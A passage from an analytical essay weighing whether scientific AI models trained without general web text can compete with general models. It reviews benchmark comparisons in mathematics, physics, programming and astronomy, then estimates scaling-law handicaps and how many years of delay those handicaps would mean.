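| Most of the web, but no whole kind of writing | Little, compared with models from 2023 | A comparison with today's best general mixes |
| All general text | From nothing in biomedical labelling to 13 points or more in contest mathematics | A large model trained on papers and code, with a matched general model |

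The loss barely grows when only narrow parts of the data are removed. It may grow quickly as the removal nears completion, but the evidence doesn't show where that faster growth begins. If it begins only at the last percent or so, a developer could avoid most of the loss by keeping a small sample of general text. One percent of the web pages in the Olmo 3 mix would be about 45 billion tokens, over four times as much as Hassid and colleagues used. A developer could choose the pages that reveal least about people, but none of these experiments tested whether such text would help as much.

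## Do specialists or generalists lead today?

As of late 2026, general models lead in mathematics, theoretical physics, programming and answering science questions. Specialists lead in weather forecasting and in predicting the structure and behaviour of biological molecules. These systems differ in much more than their training data, so the rankings are weaker evidence about the value of general text than they seem.

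### Famous problems in mathematics

One of the best-known recent results is in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), which concerns how long it takes to find out whether any values of n true-or-false variables make a given expression true. In the version called 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions on at most three variables each, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Better methods were known, but their exponents still grew in proportion to n. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

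Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. Here, o(n) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows, such as n/log(n). An internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and a Lean proof confirms the result. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

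The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is too many for any computer to store.

In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). Mathematicians had long assumed that square grids were roughly the best arrangement. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, according to the news report *OpenAI's Reasoning Model Disproves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture Using Number Theory*.

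According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used existing tools, though applying them to this problem seems to have been new. Scientific American describes another AI proof similarly, as a combination of methods that people had already tried. If this is typical, these models succeed partly because they know a lot of mathematics from different fields and can combine it. That knowledge is in papers and textbooks, which the mildest restriction on training data would keep.

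A third case shows some abilities that are harder to trace to mathematical text. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it found a new lower bound related to the same function. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified with several proof checkers.

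Claude had to turn a vague request into a research plan and divide the work among its copies. Training on general text might help with both. A model without that training might need a more precise request, or a separate program to divide the work, but it wouldn't necessarily be worse at the mathematics.

### Research calculations in physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested general models on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems contributed by specialists. A program can check each answer, but the answers are hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

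One problem is to find the Page time (a turning point in how information escapes) of a certain black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. A published paper solves a similar problem in five-dimensional spacetime. An agent has to adapt the equations to four dimensions, then solve them numerically, taking care at points where they break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

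Each agent attempted the problems once with access to the web and once without:

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost under $3 per problem on average. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of them wrong, but the contributors then found errors in their own solutions, and those answers turned out to be correct.

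Removing web access lowered the average score by less than one problem. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This is mildly encouraging for restricted training, which could include the same papers. But the study tested no specialist, and all the models it tested were trained on general text, so including that text cannot explain the difference of 28 problems between the best and worst agents with web access.

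AI agents have not yet made a major breakthrough in theoretical physics. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents tend to propose uninteresting problems and are poor at switching to an easier but still interesting problem when the first proves too hard. The study doesn't show whether different training data would change this.

### From contest strategies to general coding agents

Programming has an unusually direct comparison between a specialised system and a more general one, in OpenAI's 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It started from the general reasoning model o1 and trained it further on programming. Engineers also designed a strategy for the contest:

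1. The model writes thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem.
2. It writes test inputs, and the system groups together programs that give the same outputs.
3. The system ranks the groups and submits programs from the most promising ones, up to the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

With this strategy, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants. It reached 362 points, just above the gold-medal threshold, only when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. The later model o3 scored 396 points within the normal submission limit, without the hand-made strategy. Through reinforcement learning, it had come to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with a faster program's.

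This is good evidence that more training can replace a hand-made strategy, but not that general text helps, because both systems came from models with general pretraining and o3 had also received far more reinforcement learning.

The leading coding agents now use general models too. Chandra and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so systems people use to write software also got the top two physics scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nearly matched Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, is also a general model.

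### Questions about experiments

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 general models with four science-specialised ones. Its benchmark, SEE, has 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Most questions require the model to interpret evidence such as a spectrum, a microscope image or a photograph of a gel. The general models averaged 37.3 percent and the specialised models 25.0 percent. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 percent, and the best specialised model scored 29.0 percent.

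SEE's four scientific models all come from Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern series, because few scientific models can take images as input. One of them, Intern-S1-Pro, counts as a specialist in SEE but was the generalist in its developers' own comparison with a biology specialist. SEE can't show what happens when a developer leaves out general text, because none of its specialists was trained without it.

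SEE also depends heavily on vision. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on average. The most common error was reading an image imprecisely, which accounted for about a third of the typical model's mistakes. A model might need more training on images to fix this, whatever text it learned from. In another fifth of the errors, the model gave a familiar scientific explanation that the image contradicted. A model trained only on papers could easily make the same mistake.

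Han and colleagues suggest that the general models may do better because they reason more broadly and use visual evidence better. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in scale, training and settings.

### Astronomy specialists and their closest relatives

An astronomy study gives clearer evidence because it includes general models close in size to the specialists. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, collected free-response questions from the American astronomy olympiad and gave all the models the 204 that didn't need an image. GPT-5 gave each answer 1 point if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

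GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708, and the best astronomy model, AstroSage 70B, averaged 0.333. Against general models of similar size, however, two of the three specialists came out ahead:

| Specialist | Average score | Similar general model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | 0.333 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.260 |
| AstroSage 8B | 0.101 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | 0.083 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.120 |

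The second row is misleading because Llama 3.1 8B appears to be a base model without post-training. It scored half as much as Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model an eighth of its size. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had post-training, beat AstroSage 8B.

The 70-billion-parameter comparison is better. AstroSage leads there by about 15 correct answers out of 204. But its developers also trained it to reason at length, so astronomy text may not explain the whole lead. GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller general model that also reasons, scored 0.328, nearly matching AstroSage. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers instead of GPT-5, GPT-OSS 20B led by 0.488 to 0.363.

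Lama and colleagues warn that none of the three astronomy models started from the strongest general models now available, so the study isn't a definitive test of specialisation. It is an even weaker test of restricted training, because all three had general pretraining before they specialised. The olympiad questions are also public, so models trained on a lot of web text are especially likely to have seen them.

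### Where specialists still lead

Weather forecasting is a clear success for models that learn without prose. Google DeepMind's 2024 model GenCast learned from about 40 years of global weather records that combine measurements with a physical model of the atmosphere. It predicts the weather 12 hours ahead from the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier, then feeds each prediction back in to build a 15-day forecast in 30 steps. GenCast beat the leading physics-based system of the time on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own machine-learned model alongside its physical one.

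The evidence that these weather models forecast well comes from comparisons with physics-based forecasts, not with language models. A language model is badly suited to the job, since a global forecast consists of millions of numbers on a grid. A general agent that needed a forecast would do better to run a weather model than to predict the numbers itself. Likewise, AlphaFold and ESMFold2 remain the natural tools for predicting protein structures.

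Similarly, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored far below the specialist on the biology benchmark that Intern-S1-Pro's developers used. Many of its tasks require producing a number or a label from a sequence, and papers rarely explain how to do that.

In *Building an AI Polymath*, Ho (2026) argues that scientific AI needs to learn from telescopes, sensors and simulations as well as from text. She proposes a single model trained on data from many sciences. In small and medium-sized tests, models of fluids improved in areas such as aerodynamics and astrophysics after training first on simulations of biological fluids or oceans. A scientific model may therefore benefit from data from other sciences, even without general text. Ho also writes that language models "cannot reason from first principles" about physical phenomena, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results in theoretical physics.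 Those results are weaker evidence against her point about measurements, because TheoPhysEval gave the agents calculations to do, not raw data to interpret.

Specialist models can also still beat general ones at narrow text tasks. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares two models that sort reports of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT, which was pretrained on writing about armed conflict, was right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for ModernBERT, a general model that Meher fine-tuned for the task. Meher attributes most of the gap to three rare types of attack, such as hijackings. But these make up under 2 percent of the labels, so missing all of them would explain only about half the gap. The general model must also have made other errors, perhaps including false alarms.

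ConfliBERT's success offers little support for a safety plan that keeps models ignorant of people. Its specialist training text included news reports and policy documents about human violence, which such a plan would remove.

### Unequal budgets

No developer has trained a restricted scientific model with close to the compute used for frontier models. The table lists three of the largest attempts, and its last column compares their training compute with that of Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

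| Model | Main training data | Training operations | Grok 4's compute, relative to this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 230 times |
| Galactica | Scientific papers | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1,500 times |
| ESMC | Protein sequences | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2,100 times |

The figures for Evo 2 and Galactica come from the 6ND rule. The Evo 2 figure assumes a single pass over 9 trillion letters, with one token per letter.

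Differences this large could hide almost any effect of the data. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 1,500 times less compute would have about three times as much removable loss, even if both trained on the same text. Some of the general models in these rankings also had an advantage that outsiders can't measure. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question in mathematics, with an internal model it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

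The generalists are also heavily trained in science. Olmo 3's pretraining included about three times as many tokens of mathematics, code and academic papers as Galactica's whole training run, not counting Olmo 3's additional training on reasoning. The leading companies don't publish their data mixes, but their models' skill at proofs and programming suggests that those mixes also include a lot of technical text.

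Restricted training has arguably never been properly tested at this scale. General models lead, but they also had extra compute, technical data and reinforcement learning, so their lead doesn't show that general text was essential. The lack of a proper test isn't evidence for restricted training either. Where researchers held compute or model size roughly equal, the results were mixed. General text made no clear difference to PubMedBERT, for example, but it helped GPT-f.

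## Does the gap widen with scale, and would restricted training be uncompetitive?

Most of the controlled comparisons so far used small models, often of a single size. A developer who wanted to build a restricted model near the frontier would need to know how the gap changes as models grow. For a training budget of C operations, the gap is

Δ(C) = L_restricted(C) − L_general(C)

where both losses come from the same held-out scientific text.

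*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, defines a related gap between general language-based models and models whose design builds in the structure of a task, such as networks made for graphs. Both kinds improve with size, so the gap could shrink, stay the same or grow. Rezaee looked for studies that scale both together and measure the difference, and found none.

The closest precedents come from physics. Brehmer and colleagues trained networks with and without built-in symmetry to predict the motion of rigid bodies, and reported the gap between them at different levels of compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied models of the forces between atoms and found that the scaling-law exponent depended on the model's design, and that designs with built-in symmetry kept their advantage as the models grew.

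Rezaee's review is about model design, so it provides no direct evidence on training data, but it shows what the right experiment would look like and why existing comparisons can't replace it. Of the 43 main studies Rezaee assessed, 86 percent didn't report enough to judge whether the competing models had equal budgets. The same omission is the main problem with today's rankings of specialis​t and generalist models.

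### Three ways the gap could change

A shrinking loss gap doesn't necessarily mean a shrinking handicap. Suppose leaving out general text doubles the data term in the scaling law, from B·D^(−β) to 2B·D^(−β), and changes nothing else. To match a general model trained on D tokens, a restricted model of the same size needs D′ tokens, where

2B·D′^(−β) = B·D^(−β), so D′/D = 2^(1/β)

With β = 0.28, the ratio is about 12 at every scale. If both developers split their compute optimally between model size and data, the restricted one also needs about 12 times the compute. But the loss gap at equal size and data is B·D^(−β), which falls from 0.16 at 1.4 trillion tokens to 0.045 at 140 trillion, so a developer who looked only at the loss might think the problem was going away.

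Restricted training could instead make the loss fall more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the two models start level, but the restricted model's data exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.28. When the general model's data have grown x-fold, the restricted model's data must have grown by a factor of x^(0.28/0.25), or x^1.12, to reach the same loss, so the handicap is x^0.12.

| Growth in the general model's data | Handicap with a doubled data term | Handicap with the worse exponent |
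|---|---|---|
| None | 12 times | 1 time |
| 10 times | 12 times | 1.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 12 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 million times | 12 times | 5.2 times |

The data would have to grow about a billionfold before a slightly worse exponent did as much harm as the doubled data term, so it might matter little for the next few generations of models. With a much worse exponent of 0.20, however, the handicap would reach 16 after the data grew a thousandfold.

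The last possibility is a data ceiling, where the restricted developer has used all the useful scientific text and repeating it no longer helps. Once the general model reaches a lower loss than the restricted model can, the handicap becomes infinite, even if general text made no difference until then.

### Models trained at several sizes

The most direct evidence on restricted training at different model sizes comes from code. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained three sets of 117 models each, one on pure code, one on a mix with 30 percent ordinary text and one on a mix with 70 percent ordinary text. The models had 0.2 billion to 3.8 billion parameters. The team fitted a scaling law to each set and compared the losses on held-out code.

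For a model of about 1 billion parameters, training on pure code gave the lowest loss at every amount of data. Loss also levelled off sooner for the mixes of code and ordinary text as models grew, so the gap widened in favour of restricted training. Models were matched by the number of code tokens, which gave the mixes an advantage. The model trained on the 30 percent mix still had a higher loss than the pure-code model, even though it was trained on the same amount of code plus the ordinary text.

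Luo and colleagues also report that text helps very small models, mainly those under 100 million parameters. They trained no models that small, so this part of the result depends on extrapolating the fitted law. More importantly, they measured only how well the models predicted code. A model could do this well and still misunderstand a request written in English. Their largest run, a pure-code model used to check the fit, took 5.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 90,000 times fewer than Grok 4's training.

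Two studies in other fields, by contrast, suggest that larger models gain more from pretraining. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compares models of particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, at twelve sizes. Pretraining on simulated physics that included hypothetical particles lowered the loss at every size, and larger models benefited more. Hernandez and colleagues' size exponent for Python implies the same pattern. But a restricted developer could also pretrain on simulated physics, as the jet models did.

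The gaps that Hassid and colleagues measured on contest problems didn't grow steadily from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Malaquias Junior and colleagues expected larger models to benefit less from a narrow final stage of training, but found that they benefited more. However, all their models had general pretraining.

None of these experiments supports a particular exponent for science as a whole. For code, the direct evidence favours restricted training. For contest mathematics, the gap looks more like a roughly constant handicap than a growing one, although four model sizes are too few to be sure.

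### Does the excluded text become more useful?

Studies of data filtering approach the question from the other side, by asking how much of the web a developer should keep as compute grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which selected pages by their similarity to test questions, the best share to keep was about 3 percent at 10^20 operations, 10 percent at 10^22 and 30 percent at 10^23. The fitted rule is

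F = 4 × 10^(−5) · C^0.25

where F is the percentage kept. Taken literally, it reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10^25 operations, less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute. But the models behind the fit used at most 6 × 10^21 operations, so even the 30 percent figure is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes similar experiments that found no clear trend after accounting for noise, and suggests that the extrapolation explains the disagreement.

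Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models for many passes over 670 million tokens of raw web text and over five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. Small models did better with filtering, but from 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. Even documents with their words in random order helped a large enough model, perhaps because they still showed which words tend to occur together.

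The advantage of filtering lasted longer with more data. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text from a standard filter after about one pass over 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes over 10 billion tokens. For a raw collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times Grok 4's compute.

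These results make it less safe to assume that text which is useless today will remain useless. Their relevance to science is limited, though, because the filters removed poor-quality pages rather than subjects, and the tests measured loss on general and educational text. Worse predictions of the kind of text that was removed are weak evidence of worse performance in chemistry. The experiments do show why the harm from leaving text out might appear late. Training on poor text wastes compute while a developer has more good text than it can process, but after many passes over the good text, almost any new text can help.

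### How firm is the data ceiling?

Code and papers could support a restricted model close to today's frontier if most ordinary software is useful, but data would limit the model at a much smaller scale if only the 1.4 trillion selected tokens are. Models may also need more training data per parameter for code than for prose. At a budget of 5.4 × 10^21 operations, Luo and colleagues got the lowest loss with 150 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 6 trillion tokens would suit a model with 40 billion parameters, trained with about 1/350 of Grok 4's compute. The same tokens could also train a larger model, since Luo and colleagues' model with only 20 tokens per parameter had a loss just 1.2 percent higher.

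Beyond the efficient size, the loss still has a floor, but better training methods can lower it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a formula in which a fixed dataset has a best model size, which eventually stops growing as compute increases. Even with strong weight decay, experiments by Kim and colleagues with 200 million tokens pointed to a floor of 3.43 for the loss. Averaging many models with 300 million parameters lowered the predicted floor to 3.34, and retuning the models for averaging lowered it to 3.27. Xu and colleagues found that the standard scaling law fits poorly when data are scarce and compute is plentiful, so predictions of the floor are unreliable.

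General text can raise the limit on useful training by making repetition of scarce data less harmful. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports results from over 2,000 models trained on mixes of scarce and plentiful text. The scarce text included German, mathematical web pages and scientific papers. It remained useful for 15 to 20 passes when mixed with plentiful text, compared with about four when used alone. In one example with 50 million German tokens, the best mix was 90 percent English for the smallest model and 98 percent for a model five times as large.

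Their formula for the effective amount of data is

D_eff = (1 − h)·D + τ·D_T

- D is the total number of training tokens, and h is the share from the scarce field.
- D_T is the value of the scarce tokens after allowing for repetition. It levels off as the number of passes grows.
- τ is how much a scarce token is worth compared with a general one.

In the formula, a restricted model that trains only on the scarce field has h = 1, so its effective data level off with D_T, but a model that also trains on general text has no such limit. The lack of a limit can't be quite right, because it implies that enough English would eventually remove all the loss from having too little German, and Barnett's experiments found a transfer gap that more general pretraining doesn't close. The formula also predicted the loss of larger models only moderately well. For the largest size, it explained 73 percent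 of the variation in mathematics loss, hardly more than the 71 percent explained by a version that ignored repetition.

Text other than general prose may also protect against overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python into scarce English helped on language tasks as much as doubling the number of tokens. Code and physics papers might also protect a model from overfitting to a small chemistry collection, but they can't do so for the restricted corpus as a whole, because they are already part of it.

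General developers have a limited supply of data too. The raw web collection that Mohri and colleagues used has 240 trillion tokens, and a lightly filtered version has 24 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the data. One pass over 24 trillion tokens therefore takes 16 times the compute of one pass over 6 trillion, and one pass over 240 trillion takes 1,600 times. General developers' lead from extra data could be small or very large, depending on how much of the raw web is useful for science.

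### From compute to years

If a restricted model needs k times the compute of a general one, and frontier training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the restricted model is behind by

years = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that growth is currently about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Growth could slow, so the table also includes a rate of 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing.

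| Compute multiplier k | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 4 | Delay at g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |

The multiplier of 12 from the earlier example, in which the data term doubled, would mean a delay of about 18 months, while the multiplier of 1.9 from the *Code Llama* comparison would mean about five months.

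With a constant multiplier, the restricted model stays the same number of years behind. With the slightly worse exponent of 0.25, the delay would grow slowly. The exponents for loss against compute would be about 0.154 and 0.144, so the compute handicap would grow as x^0.066, where x is now the growth in compute. After t years x is g^t, which adds 0.066t years to the delay, or three and a half weeks each year. At a data ceiling, the restricted model would fall behind by a full year every year until general models reached a ceiling of their own.

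Training compute may grow more slowly in the future, for two reasons. First, the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, which has provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs longer than nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Second, the leading companies may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, as Epoch AI points out, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. Slower growth would make the same handicap last longer, though it would also leave general developers with less new compute each year.

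The formula assumes that a restricted developer has as much compute as its general rivals. Most would have less, and a company already using all its chips can't quickly get ten times as many, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

### Better methods and reinforcement learning

Better algorithms have an effect similar to more compute. If they make each operation s times as useful every year, for everyone, the delay becomes

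ln k / ln(g·s)

If s were 3, which is only an assumption, a tenfold handicap at g = 5 would set restricted developers back about 10 months instead of 17. Methods that get more from scarce data could help these developers even more, because they reach the ceiling first. Kim and colleagues' averaging method, for example, takes a lot of compute to run, but they kept 83 percent of the improvement by training one model to imitate an average of eight.

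Other advances could help general developers more than restricted ones. A general model can clean web pages, write worked solutions or translate problems into Lean, and a strict restriction would forbid using its output. If such methods made general training 20 percent more efficient each year and did nothing for restricted training, k would double in about four years.

Reinforcement learning could shorten the estimated delay. Suppose a general developer splits its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the restricted developer needs ten times as much for pretraining but no more for reinforcement learning. The restricted developer then needs 5.5 times as much compute in total (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), and the delay at fivefold annual growth falls from 1.4 years to about 1.1. In mathematics and programming, a checker also provides feedback without requiring more text,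 so reinforcement learning could partly get around the data ceiling.

That calculation assumes that both models learn equally well from practice once the restricted one has caught up in pretraining. The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty is larger if a developer can't afford the extra pretraining needed to catch up. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that for language models with 1 billion parameters, increasing general pretraining from 80 billion to 320 billion tokens barely improved the results of reinforcement learning. The benefit levelled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. A model may therefore need only a limited amount of general text before it can learn from practice, although *EvoLM* did not test a model trained without any general text.

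### Would a delay rule out restricted training?

Whether restricted training is training competitive, in Hubinger's sense, depends on how large a lead its developer has. Turning the delay formula around gives the largest handicap that a given lead can cover:

k = g^lead

At fivefold annual growth, a three-month lead offsets only a 1.5-fold handicap, a six-month lead offsets a 2.2-fold one, and a one-year lead offsets a fivefold one. A tenfold handicap would use up a 17-month lead, so a developer who was only slightly ahead would have to let a competitor pass or give up the restriction.

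On this view, even a moderate handicap is reason enough to reject restricted training. A cautious developer who falls behind doesn't stop anyone else from building general models, and may lose the customers who pay for its next training run. The restricted product would also do less. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that selecting data for ten tests, instead of using a standard filter, raised the average score on those tests from 64.8 to 66.5 but lowered the average on 39 other tests from 46.3 to 44.2. Leaving out all general text would probably cause much larger losses on tasks outside science, and many customers want one system for everything.

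The argument is persuasive for a company whose main product is a general assistant, but weaker for a laboratory that wants a theorem prover or a protein model. The laboratory doesn't need to match the frontier at everything, and its training runs can be small. If restriction multiplied the compute needed for a run the size of ESMC's by ten, the run would still use only about 1/200 of Grok 4's compute. A prover that is 17 months behind could still be very useful if it does the job and is safer to run.

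Common rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. If every developer had to train its most capable scientific models under the same restriction, the whole field would advance later, but no developer would fall behind a rival by complying. The rules would be difficult to enforce because a developer who secretly added general text would gain a factor of k. If k were 1.2, there would be little reason to cheat, but if it were 10, cheating would give more than a year's head start. Inspectors would need to examine the training data as well as count the chips.

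A tiny amount of general text might make the dispute less important. If a small sample of web pages helped larger models and other sciences as much as it helped Hassid and colleagues' larger models in contest mathematics, k might fall close to 1. Such a sample would help less against a data ceiling. The best mixes in Sedova and colleagues' German example were at least 90 percent general text, so a field with very little data of its own would need a lot of other text, only some of which could come from other sciences.
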